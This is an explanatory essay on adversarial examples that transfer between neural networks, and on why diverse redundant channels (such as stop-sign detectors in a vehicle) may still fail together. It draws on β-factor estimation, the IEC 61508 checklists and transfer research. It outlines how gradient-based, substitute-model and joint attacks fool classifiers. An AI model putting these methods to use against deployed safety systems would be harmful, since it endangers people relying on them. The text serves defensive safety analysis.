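# Adversarial examples that transfer between neural networks, and the limits of diversity as a defence against common-cause failure

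## Redundant channels, common causes and adversarial examples

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving the same safety function to several parts of a system, called channels, so that the function survives when one of them fails. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes two or more channels fail. The usual defence is diversity, which means building the channels differently in the expectation that different designs will not fail together. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one neural network also fools another with a different design. If the channels of a safety system are neural networks, transfer casts doubt on the value of their diversity.

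A vehicle might use two neural networks to detect stop signs in images from the same camera. One is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and combines edges into shapes. The other is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The vehicle would brake if either network detected a stop sign.

### Channels, votes and shared causes

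Engineers call this rule one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), because one working channel out of two is enough. The vehicle runs a stop sign only if both networks miss it, but a false report from either network makes it stop unnecessarily. Under two-out-of-two voting (2oo2), the vehicle brakes only when both networks report a sign. Unnecessary stops become rare, but a miss by either network sends the vehicle through the junction. Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) adds a third network, and the vehicle brakes when at least two report a sign. If one network misses a sign, or reports one that isn't there, the other two can outvote it.

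Suppose two networks each have a probability p of missing a stop sign, where p is 1 in 1,000. The probability that both miss it is p multiplied by the probability that the second misses it, given that the first has. If a miss by the first does not change the probability of a miss by the second, the failures are independent and the joint probability is p², or one in a million. If a miss by the first makes a miss by the second more likely, the joint probability is higher than p². Rausand calls this positive dependence in *Common Cause Failures*.

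A shared cause can make a redundant system much more likely to fail than it would be if its components failed independently. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives the example of fifteen components in parallel, each of which fails with probability 0.2. If they failed independently, the probability of all fifteen failing would be only 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if they all depend on one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the system is about 300,000 times more likely to fail, and adding a sixteenth component would not reduce the risk from the power supply.

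Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failure has no generally accepted definition, despite almost five decades of analysis. The definition they quote from IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, requires concurrent failures of two or more separate channels that lead to system failure. Their division of the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor is more useful here. The root cause is the reason an item fails, and the coupling factor is the property that makes several items susceptible to the same root cause. In the vehicle, low sun that washes out the picture is a root cause, and the shared camera is the coupling factor because it exposes both networks to the glare.

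Their list of coupling factors includes the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. A designer can address all of these, for instance by fitting a second camera or hiring a second development team. The list also includes "same function", which the designer cannot change, because channels that did different jobs would not be redundant.

Diversity targets the coupling factors, and it matters more for software than for hardware such as valves. Two identical valves can wear out on different days, but two identical networks give the same answer when they receive the same image, so the second copy protects only against a fault in the computer that runs it. This is why pairing a convolutional network with a transformer is appealing.

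Diverse software has a good record. The Centre for Software Reliability (CSR) at City University London cites the flight-control computers of Airbus aircraft and railway signalling systems, which ran for many years with no reported safety-relevant failures attributed to software design faults. But nobody could have calculated this record beforehand by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each and recording which versions failed on each case. They found that the failures were not independent. CSR concludes that two channels which each fail once in 1,000 demands cannot be expected to make a system that fails once in a million. Diversity still improved reliability. Knight and Leveson used their records to calculate how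 every possible two-out-of-three system would have performed, and on average these systems were about ten times more reliable than a single version.

### The β-factor

Engineers most often quantify the remaining dependence between channels with the β-factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a channel's failures that an analyst assumes will affect all channels. Rausand and Lundteigen also interpret it as the probability that a channel's failure is a common-cause failure.

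With β in hand the joint failure splits into two terms. Of each network's failures, a share β comes from common causes and a share 1 − β is its own. The one-out-of-two system fails if a common cause strikes, or if both networks happen to fail separately:

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Let β be 5% and p again 1 in 1,000. The first term gives 50 misses in a million stop signs, the second less than one. So the joint probability is about βp, roughly fifty times the p² of the independent case, and nearly everything depends on β. The hardware formula that Rausand and Lundteigen give for two identical channels has the same shape:

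average probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test reveals them, and τ is the time between tests. A single channel has an average failure probability of about λτ/2, which corresponds to p, so the second term is again βp. For two-out-of-three voting, the first term is three times as large and the second is unchanged.

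Applied to the vehicle, the arithmetic comes out as follows. One network on its own would miss 1,000 signs in a million.

| Voting rule | The vehicle misses a sign when | Misses per million signs, independent failures | Misses per million signs, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | both networks miss it | 1 | 51 |
| Two-out-of-two | either network misses it | 1,999 | about 1,950 |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two of three miss it | 3 | 53 |

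The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel, which is harmless with two channels but pessimistic with more. Fleming also meant it for identical channels. For channels that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean of their failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude.

It does, however, give a precise meaning to the claim for diversity in a safety argument. Two copies of one network on one camera have a β close to 100%, and the pair misses about as many signs as a single network, 1,000 in a million. If engineers replace one copy with a vision transformer and put β at 5%, the estimate drops to 51 in a million. The diversity credit is this reduction in estimated joint failure, which they claim because the channels differ. It is only as reliable as the 5% figure, which engineers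 base on expert judgement, a checklist or records of past failures.

A trained network does not wear out, and in normal use it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. So p is the share of the stop signs on the vehicle's roads that the network gets wrong, and βp is roughly the share that both networks get wrong. Both shares change when the mix of signs changes, even if the networks stay the same. A failure can be called ordinary if nobody chose the input in order to cause it, as when a sign is half hidden by a branch or covered in snow. Failure records and road tests sample ordinary failures, whereas an attacker chooses the input to cause a failure.

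### The terms of an attack

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that, among other things, should still look like a valid input to a human. For images, researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4. Changes this small are very hard to see on a photograph of a stop sign.

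The attacker has to solve an optimisation problem, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is wrong. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. At each step, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, moves the value slightly in that direction, and cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. After a few steps, the network may no longer classify the image as a stop sign.

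The calculation needs the network's weights, so this is a white-box attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the model. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. An untargeted attack is enough to make the vehicle run a stop sign, since it does not matter whether the network classifies the sign as a speed limit or as an unrelated object. Making the vehicle brake on an open road takes a targeted attack, because the network has to classify something else as a stop sign.

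Suppose the attacker has a copy of the convolutional network but has no access to the transformer. The attacker alters an image to fool the convolutional network, the source model, and hopes that it also fools the transformer, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of inputs, among those the target originally got right, that it gets wrong once they are altered using the source model. An attacker with access to both models could instead mount a joint attack, optimising one image against both.

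Studies define transfer differently, and this can change a published figure considerably. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" that counts only the altered images that fooled the source network. Suppose a transformer classifies 1,000 signs correctly, an attack fools the convolutional source network on 800 of them, and 200 of those 800 also fool the transformer. The fooling rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. The transfer rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, if none of the 200 images that failed to fool the source network fools the transformer.

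### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" and first reported that such examples transfer between networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they produced a set of barely altered photographs, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". They expected such a delicate flaw to be an accident of one network's training, so they tested the altered images on other networks.

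Szegedy and colleagues' clearest test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks: A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. The smallest changes that fooled one network transferred weakly to the others, which misread between 5% and 26% of the altered digits. They then enlarged the same changes from a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

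| Digits altered to fool | Misread by A | Misread by B | Misread by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The bottom row matters most for redundancy. Random noise of the same size left all three networks nearly as accurate, so an engineer who had tested them only with noise would have thought them robust. The rows above show that different layer sizes gave A and B almost no protection from changes made on each other. Different training data gave more protection, but 22% to 50% of the altered digits still fooled the other network. Combining the two differences did not reliably help. Changes made on C fooled B, which differed from C in both respects, more often than they fooled A, which differed only in training data.

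These are early results on small networks, none of them convolutional, and the measure is rough because Szegedy and colleagues counted all errors on the altered images, including digits that the target would have misread anyway. In a second comparison, of six models, one simple classifier misread 21.1% of the digits altered to fool another network. This is not evidence of transfer, because the classifier also misread 21.2% of the originals.

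Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether transfer was limited to neural networks. They trained five kinds of classifier on the same digits: a deep neural network, logistic regression (which adds up weighted pixel values), a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between classes), a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests) and a nearest-neighbour method (which compares each image with stored ones). These have far less in common than a convolutional network and a transformer, but the support vector machine still misread 91.43% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misread 87.42%. The deep network was fooled least often, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% of altered digits, depending on which kind of classifier they were made to fool.

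Papernot and colleagues also combined the five classifiers by taking their most frequent answer, which is close to what a safety engineer would build. The combined system still got up to 44.14% of the altered digits wrong. They thought the weakness of each classifier was the most likely reason. However, for most of the attacks they allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of its full range, about sixteen times the 4/255 mentioned above, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks that a person would not notice.

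The same work showed that attackers need much less inside knowledge of their target. Papernot and colleagues used the answers to 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to train a logistic regression model that imitated them. They then used this model to generate adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

They say adversarial examples transfer on one condition, that both models perform the same task. Redundant channels always meet this condition. The vehicle's two networks differ in design, which may well keep many of their failures from happening together on ordinary roads. Does the difference in design also keep them from failing together when someone deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures?

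## What hardware common-cause checklists ask

Long before engineers used neural networks, they faced a similar question about hardware: how much less often will two controllers fail together if they differ? Few projects have enough records of common-cause failures to calculate a β-factor, so engineers often answer a checklist about the design and its upkeep, add up the points and look up β in a table. A widely used checklist is in Annex D of Part 6 of IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

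An early draft of Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) lists every question and score. The scores below come from that draft, so they illustrate the method but should not be used in calculations today. IEC's second edition (2010), which is still in force, keeps the scoring method but adds a table for systems with more redundancy than one-out-of-two.

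IEC (2025) sent a draft of Part 6 of the third edition to its national committees for a vote, with a warning not to use it for reference. The 61508 Association expects the finished edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft introduces new ways to estimate β for the devices on a circuit board and for complex semiconductors. Its list of changes contains nothing about neural networks.

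### Eight groups of questions

The checklist in the 1997 draft has 39 questions in eight groups. Engineers answer them separately for the sensors, the logic (the electronics that determine the response) and the actuators (the parts that act, such as brakes), because these operate in different conditions. For example, the logic may be in a controlled room while the sensors are on outdoor pipework. Each "yes" adds points, and a higher total gives a lower β.

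| Group | One of its questions | Points for logic | A shared cause it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels on separate circuit boards? | 4 | Damage that spreads across a board |
| Diversity and redundancy | Do the channels use different electrical technologies, such as a relay and a programmable device? | 7 | A stress that disables one technology |
| Complexity and experience | Has the same hardware run for over five years in similar environments? | 2.5 | An undiscovered weakness in the hardware |
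| Analysis and feedback | Did design reviews consider common-cause failures? | 3 | A dependence that the designers overlooked |
| Procedures | Do technicians service the channels at different times and let the self-tests run in between? | 2 | The same maintenance error in every channel |
| Competence and training | Do maintenance staff have training in common-cause failures? | 5 | A mistake made out of ignorance |
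| Environmental control | Will the system stay within the range of temperature, humidity, corrosion, dust and vibration over which it was tested? | 4 | Heat, damp or vibration |
| Environmental testing | Has the system passed immunity tests for all relevant environmental influences? | 20 | Electromagnetic interference, heat, shock |

The logic can score up to 10 points for separation: 3 for routing the signal cables apart, 4 for separate circuit boards and 3 for separate cabinets. The points accumulate, so a system with separate cabinets also gets the points for separate boards.

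Differences in physical construction earn the most points in the diversity questions. A relay paired with a programmable device earns 7 points, and ordinary electronics paired with a programmable device earn 5. Sensors earn at most 7.5 points for diversity, when they measure by different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature. Differences between people earn less. Channels get 2 points if their designers did not communicate during the design work, and 2.5 if different people maintain them at different times.

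Environmental testing has a single question, which carries more points than any other on the list. A system scores 20 points if it has passed tests for electromagnetic interference, temperature, vibration, shock, humidity and any other relevant influence, at the levels specified in recognised standards. This is twice the maximum for separation. The weighting makes sense for hardware, because a controller that has withstood heat and vibration in a test chamber is less likely to fail under those conditions in the plant, whether or not the controller paired with it has a different design.

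An engineer could collect most of the points from one or two groups, so IEC strongly recommends that each group supply at least 5% of the total. For example, a system with 80 points should have at least 4 from procedures.

### Extra credit for catching the first failure

The points in the table above are sums of two columns, X and Y. There are two columns because hardware channels rarely fail at the same instant. IEC's example is a cooling fan that serves all the channels. When it stops, every channel starts to overheat, but they warm up at different rates and tolerate different temperatures, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. If the channels continuously test themselves and each other, they can detect the first failure and shut the plant down safely before the second.

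Column X holds the points for measures that become more effective when such tests are running, and column Y holds the rest. Using different electrical technologies scores only in X, because it tends to increase the time between the first failure and the second. Training for maintenance staff scores almost entirely in Y.

A third number, Z, depends on how many faults the tests cover and how often they run. For programmable electronics, Z is 2 if the tests cover at least 99% of faults and run more than once a minute. It falls to 0 if they run less often than every five minutes. Engineers may use a value above zero only if the system reliably reaches a safe state before the remaining channels can fail. IEC notes that process plants can rarely shut down that quickly. If a plant cannot, tests of its programmable electronics do not reduce its β.

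The engineer then calculates two scores, one for the failures that the tests cannot detect and one for those that they can:

S = X + Y (failures the tests cannot detect)

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y (failures the tests can detect)

A table converts S into β and S_D into a second factor, β_D.

| Points scored | β or β_D for logic | β or β_D for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| From 45 up to 70 | 2% | 5% |
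| From 70 up to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| At least 120 | 0.5% | 1% |

### A worked case

IEC's first example is a diverse programmable system with good self-tests, which scores X = 33.5, Y = 25.5 and Z = 2. For simplicity, the example assumes half the maximum points in every group except diversity, though real scores may be split differently. Diversity contributes 14.5 to X and 3 to Y. The draft does not list the answers behind these two figures, but they equal the total points for different electrical technologies, self-tests that use a different technology, separate designers, separate commissioning tests and separate maintenance.

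S = 33.5 + 25.5 = 59, so β = 2%

S_D = 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, so β_D = 0.5%

A second system, identical except that its channels are not diverse, scores X = 21 and Y = 23.5. Its S of 44.5 gives β = 5%, and its S_D of 86.5 gives β_D = 1%. Diversity therefore reduces β for undetected failures from 5% to 2%. If each channel fails on 1,000 demands in a million, this diversity credit lowers the common-cause term from 50 joint failures in a million demands to 20.

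The two systems' scores differ by 14.5 points, but the difference in β depends on half a point. If the system without diversity had scored 45 instead of 44.5, its β would also have been 2%. The draft's table of examples has an error at this boundary. It converts 44.5 into 2% in one row and 5% in another, and only 5% agrees with the conversion table.

### How far the points can be trusted

The steps in the conversion table would matter less if the points came from measurements, but IEC says it knew of no data on hardware common-cause failures with which to calibrate the tables, and it based them on "engineering judgement". It also calls the case for a direct relationship between common-cause failures and random hardware failures "tenuous", although every β-factor calculation assumes one. But IEC says the two do rise and fall together in practice, probably for indirect reasons. For instance,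 frequent breakdowns lead to more repairs, and each repair can introduce a fault.

The British reliability engineer David J. Smith developed another checklist, BETAPLUS, which covers similar matters but has scores calibrated against failures recorded in the field. This deals with part of the problem, but field records can only calibrate a checklist for causes that have already occurred, and these are overwhelmingly ordinary.

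Recent work on railways suggests that the IEC checklist's emphasis may be wrong even for ordinary failures. In *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) compared the checklist's defences with historical safety data from the railway industry and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failure, whereas the standard concentrates on design. The thesis also finds that the IEC method often gives conservative estimates, which can lead companies to add unnecessary and expensive safety features. A β from the checklist may therefore be too high for the hardware it was written for, but this does not show that it is high enough to cover causes the checklist ignores.

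The method in the 1997 draft covers only hardware failures, and the draft warns users not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. IEC gives two main reasons for excluding software. A β-factor is a share of random hardware failures, and the rate of those failures does not indicate how complex the software is. IEC also did not consider it practicable to model systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design. It leaves these to Part 3 of the standard, which tells engineers how to develop software carefully but does not calculate how often it will fail. The 2025 IEC draft still says that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

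This puts neural networks outside the annex's scope, even when no attacker is involved. When a network misses a snow-covered stop sign, nothing in the vehicle has broken, and the chip has carried out every multiplication correctly. The miss is a systematic failure, so the annex would exclude it.

### Scoring a pair of networks

An engineer could still use the checklist as an analogy. Suppose the vehicle from the previous section runs its convolutional network and its vision transformer on separate boards, and the hardware alone scores 44.5, the same as IEC's system without diversity. The engineer would then have to decide how many points the pair gets for its different architectures.

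A difference in architecture between two neural networks earns no points, because the checklist has no question about software design. If two teams developed the networks without communicating, the engineer might claim the 2 points for separate designers, but the pair would get the same 2 points if both teams had built transformers.

To claim more, the engineer would have to argue that a convolutional network and a transformer differ in the way a relay and a programmable device do. That would add 7 points, raising the score to 51.5 and reducing β from 5% to 2%. Nothing in the annex supports this step. A relay and a processor respond differently to heat and interference for physical reasons, and a laboratory can test both. For two networks, the equivalent evidence would be a test of whether images that fool one also fool the other.

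Another problem with the conversion table is that its values for logic stop at 5%. A system for which every answer was "no" would get a β of only 5%, yet the previous section's two identical networks on one camera have a β close to 100%. IEC explains the low ceiling by saying that other parts of the standard should already have reduced systematic failures. That may be a fair assumption for conventional software, but for networks it assumes what the engineer is trying to estimate.

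The credit for self-tests fits networks worst. In the cooling-fan case, the tests have minutes to catch the first failure before the second. An altered stop sign reaches both networks in the same frame, so both may fail at once. Tests of the electronics would find no fault, since the electronics are working. The vehicle could compare the two networks' answers, which would reveal an attack that fooled only one of them but not one that made both miss the sign. So even an engineer who accepts the analogy should not use the 0.5% that the worked case gives for detectable failures.

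### The 70-question extension

Researchers at Mälardalen University and the train manufacturer Alstom have proposed an update to the checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 questions to the 37 in the 2010 edition. (The two questions dropped since the 1997 draft are probably those on extra channels, which the 2010 edition handles in its new table.) Their main complaint is that IEC does not explain how it assigned points to each question, so nobody can tell how many points a new question should be worth.

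Their simpler replacement sorts the 70 questions into ten defence measures, such as separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. Each "yes" scores 1 and each "no" scores 0. A measure gives high support if it has every possible point, medium support if it has at least half, and low support otherwise. High support adds 1 to a susceptibility score, medium adds 5 and low adds 10, so a system with ten low-support measures reaches the maximum of 100. The maximum β is then 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor.

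β = (susceptibility score / 100) × ceiling

The paper's example is a set of three pressure sensors, with two-out-of-three voting, that protect a petrochemical plant from overpressure. One measure gives high support, seven give medium and two give low, so the susceptibility score is 1 + 35 + 20 = 56. With a strong safety culture, β is 56% of 10%, or 5.6%. With a poor safety culture, the same answers would give a β of 16.8%. These figures are only illustrative, because Govardhan Rao and colleagues answered the questions for one measure, separation, and assumed half marks on the sensor questions for the other nine.

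An analyst can therefore triple β by changing only the assessment of safety culture. The method can produce any value from 1% to 30%, a far wider range than IEC's 0.5% to 10%, but its inputs are still judgements. The method also counts a question that does not apply as a "yes". Four of the fifteen "separation" answers in the example are counted this way, which helps the measure reach high support.

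For neural networks, the most relevant addition is a question about whether the channels use different, separately developed embedded software. The answer could reasonably be "yes" for a convolutional network and a transformer from two teams, but the effect on β would be small. Diversity has eleven questions, and the extra point changes the result only if it raises the measure from low to medium support or completes the full set of eleven. In a company with a strong safety culture, this would lower β by 0.5 or 0.4 percentage points.

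Govardhan Rao and colleagues list AI first among the technologies that may require additional defences. They propose no such defences themselves, but they designed their scoring so that practitioners can add some. None of the 70 questions is about whether someone might deliberately cause the channels to fail. The examples in the question about external causes are fire, vehicle impact and lightning.

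### Malice and the security standards

Only one question in either checklist comes close to covering deliberate interference: whether personnel access is limited, for example by locked cabinets or an inaccessible position. In the 1997 draft, limiting access is worth 3 points for both logic and sensors. A lock keeps intruders and careless technicians away from the electronics, but it doesn't stop a hostile input that arrives through the sensor, such as an altered stop sign, because the attacker never has to touch the vehicle.

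In the checklist's defence, IEC addresses attackers elsewhere. A scope clause on the standards-development website of BSI, the British standards body, requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, in every relevant phase of a system's life. The clause does not cover precautions to stop unauthorised people from damaging the system, or set requirements for security policies. It refers readers to security documents such as the IEC 62443 series, which covers industrial control systems, for further details. Part 1 of the 2010 edition also recommends a security threat analysis where an attack is reasonably foreseeable.

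It makes sense to keep attacks out of β because the factor is a share of failures that occur at a measurable rate, and attacks have no such rate. An attacker may do nothing for years and then cause a failure on every attempt, so a β that included attacks would not accurately describe either attacks or other failures.

The findings of a security analysis do not directly affect the estimate of β, which depends only on the checklist answers and the quality of the self-tests. If security analysts discover a way to disable both channels at once, β stays the same because no checklist question covers it. If the company responds by locking the cabinet, the system gains 3 points and β may fall, even if the attacker never needed to open the cabinet. An engineer can still revise the safety argument by hand, but the checklist does not require it.

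The division of labour can still work for conventional controllers. If security measures keep attackers away from the channels' hardware and software, an estimate based on ordinary failures is reasonable. The vehicle's neural networks are harder to isolate. Passwords and encryption can protect the computer and its link to the camera, but the camera must photograph whatever stands at the roadside, including anything an attacker has put there.

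Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers both redundancy and adversarial examples. Its paragraph on errors, faults and inconsistencies allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The next paragraph, on attacks by unauthorised third parties, lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate.

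Article 15 does not address whether redundancy counts as one of those measures or whether a single adversarial example could defeat every redundant part. But both paragraphs apply to the same system, so a company that relies on two networks for robustness must also consider adversarial examples, which the IEC checklist does not require. Two newer documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, extend safety engineering to machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also discusses malicious inputs.

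### Attacks on redundant hardware

Attackers could defeat redundant channels before anyone built them from neural networks. Many safety microcontrollers have two processor cores that run in lockstep, executing the same program while a circuit compares their results. If the results differ, the chip reports an error. This works well against random faults, which seldom affect both cores in the same way. Wiersma and Pareja (2017), in *Safety ≠ Security*, deliberately induced faults in microcontrollers certified for the most demanding safety functions in cars, and concluded that the safety features did not sufficiently protect the chips from a capable attacker. The comparison still catches any disturbance that changes the result of only one core.

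The second case was a real attack. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the Triconex safety controllers, which were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency, and tried to reprogram them with malicious software later named Triton. Each controller has three main processors that vote two-out-of-three. All three run the same program, so the voting offers little protection against an attacker who can change that program.

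Redundancy nevertheless helped expose the attack. The security company FireEye (2017) reported in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* that some controllers shut the process down safely after the application code on their redundant processors failed a validation check. FireEye thought the intruders had triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. The check failed because the processors no longer matched, so it would have passed if all three had been running the same altered program.

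## Why an attack on one network can fool another

Whether an altered image fools two neural networks or only one depends on how each network's loss responds to small changes in the pixels.

### The angle between two gradients

The gradient of a network's loss with respect to its input has one number for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Call the target's gradient g_t and the source's g_s. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the target's loss rises by about

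rise ≈ δ · g_t

The dot means multiplying each pixel's change by that pixel's entry in the gradient and adding up the products. The attacker doesn't know g_t, so the attack has to follow g_s instead. The arithmetic is simplest if ε limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The most damaging small change for the source then points along g_s, and the target's loss rises by about

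rise ≈ ε × |g_t| × cos θ

where |g_t| is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result. Since a white-box attack on the target would raise its loss by ε × |g_t|, the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that transfers.

Take an image with only two pixels, a target gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, and a budget of 0.1.

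| The two gradients | Source gradient | Change to the image | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (6, 8) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| Partly aligned | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 |
| Perpendicular | (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 |
| Opposed | (−3, −4) | (−0.06, −0.08) | −0.5 |

If the two networks' gradients are aligned, the attacker can do as much damage as if they had the target's weights, but if the gradients point in opposite directions, the attack lowers the target's loss.

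Perpendicular gradients stop an attack designed on one network from transferring to the other, but an attacker with both networks can still raise both losses at once. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, −3), the attacker can move the image in the direction halfway between them, by about (0.099, 0.014). This raises each loss by 0.35, or 71% of what a separate attack on each network would achieve. In general, when the gradients are an angle θ apart, such a joint attack achieves a share cos(θ/2) of the full rise on each network. That share is still half at 120 degrees and reaches zero only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

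Even weak agreement between gradients is dangerous in real images, because they have far more than two pixels. Suppose a photograph has 150,000 pixel values, the target's gradient is equally steep in all of them, and the attacker changes each value by the full budget in the direction of the source's gradient. If the two gradients agree in sign for 55% of the values, the helpful changes outnumber the harmful ones by 10% of the total, and the attack achieves 10% of the white-box rise. Random noise of the same size agrees with the target's gradient for about half the values, and the surplus in either direction is typically only about 390 out of 150,000, or 0.26%. The transferred attack is therefore nearly 40 times as effective as the noise. This fits the weak effect of noise in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments.

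### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis and colleagues measured two quantities from the formula, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's, and added a third, the variability of the source's loss. This is how much the loss at a given point differs between copies of the source trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If it differs a lot, the attack may be relying on a quirk of one training run, which the target is unlikely to share.

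They tested these measures on handwritten 8s and 9s, training each target on 5,900 digits and each source on a different 5,900. They built six kinds of classifier, including small neural networks and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote), each in a simple and a more complex version. For every kind that they could attack with gradients, the simple version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. The simple versions were also better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source data. The higher the alignment, the closer a transferred attack tended to come to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. The main findings held in a second test, on Android malware.

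The random forests add diversity because they have no gradient to follow. This difference in design helped little on the digits, where the forests still failed under small changes made on other models. One tree tested whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The difference helped much more on the malware, because the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app and seldom affected every tree.

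An engineer who owns both channels can calculate their gradient alignment without running an attack. Gradient size is less useful for comparing designs. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing it across different learning algorithms, and in their test the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

### Gradients that turn

The formula treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient changes as the image changes. *TRS* (2021), an analysis of transfer between members of an ensemble, measures this change with a smoothness constant β (unrelated to the β-factor). A network is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most β × d. The straight-line estimate of the rise in loss is then off by at most βε²/2.

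In the two-pixel case, ε is 0.1. If β is 10, the error is at most 0.05, so perpendicular gradients keep the target's loss nearly level. If β is 1,000, the error can reach 5, ten times the rise from the aligned attack, so the loss could change substantially even if the gradients are perpendicular at the starting image.

A network's decision boundary is the line where it switches from "stop sign" to another answer. Suppose two networks have boundaries shaped like fine sawtooths, and one rises at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. The boundaries are perpendicular everywhere except at the corners, but they are so close together that a change that crosses one will nearly always cross the other.

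*TRS* proves limits in both directions. Its lower bound on the probability of transfer has the form

probability of transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S)

where S is the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients for any input and label. C and k depend on the networks separately, through their error rates, their smoothness and how well the attack works on the source. The closer S is to 1, the more transfer the bound guarantees. The upper bound shows that transfer must be low if both networks are smooth and their gradients are perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients alone are not enough.

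The bounds are more useful for explaining why attacks transfer than for predicting how often they do. S is a worst case over all possible inputs, so one image with badly aligned gradients weakens the guarantee for every other image. In the proof, smoothness makes the gradient at the original image a reliable guide to the surrounding images, which helps an attacker when the networks' gradients align and a defender when they are perpendicular. Researchers have since trained ensembles to be smooth and to have perpendicular gradients.

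### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

None of this explains why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) first measured how many different directions of attack can fool a network. An attack doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. If a fraction α of the steepest possible rise in loss is enough to fool the network, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work. For example, if a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, up to 25 directions will work.

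"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (Tramèr et al., 2017) reports tests on two fully connected networks (in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) trained on MNIST digits. Changing an image along any of 44.28 perpendicular directions, on average, fooled the source network, which was used to compute the attack, and 24.87 of these directions also fooled the target network. These directions spanned a whole region of adversarial examples, and a random mixture of them fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time.

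The figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from this pair, in which one network was a shallower version of the other. For two convolutional networks, which are closer to what a vehicle would use, only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions found on the source transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The changes were also large, with lengths of up to 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a change of that length is about eleven times the budget of 4/255.

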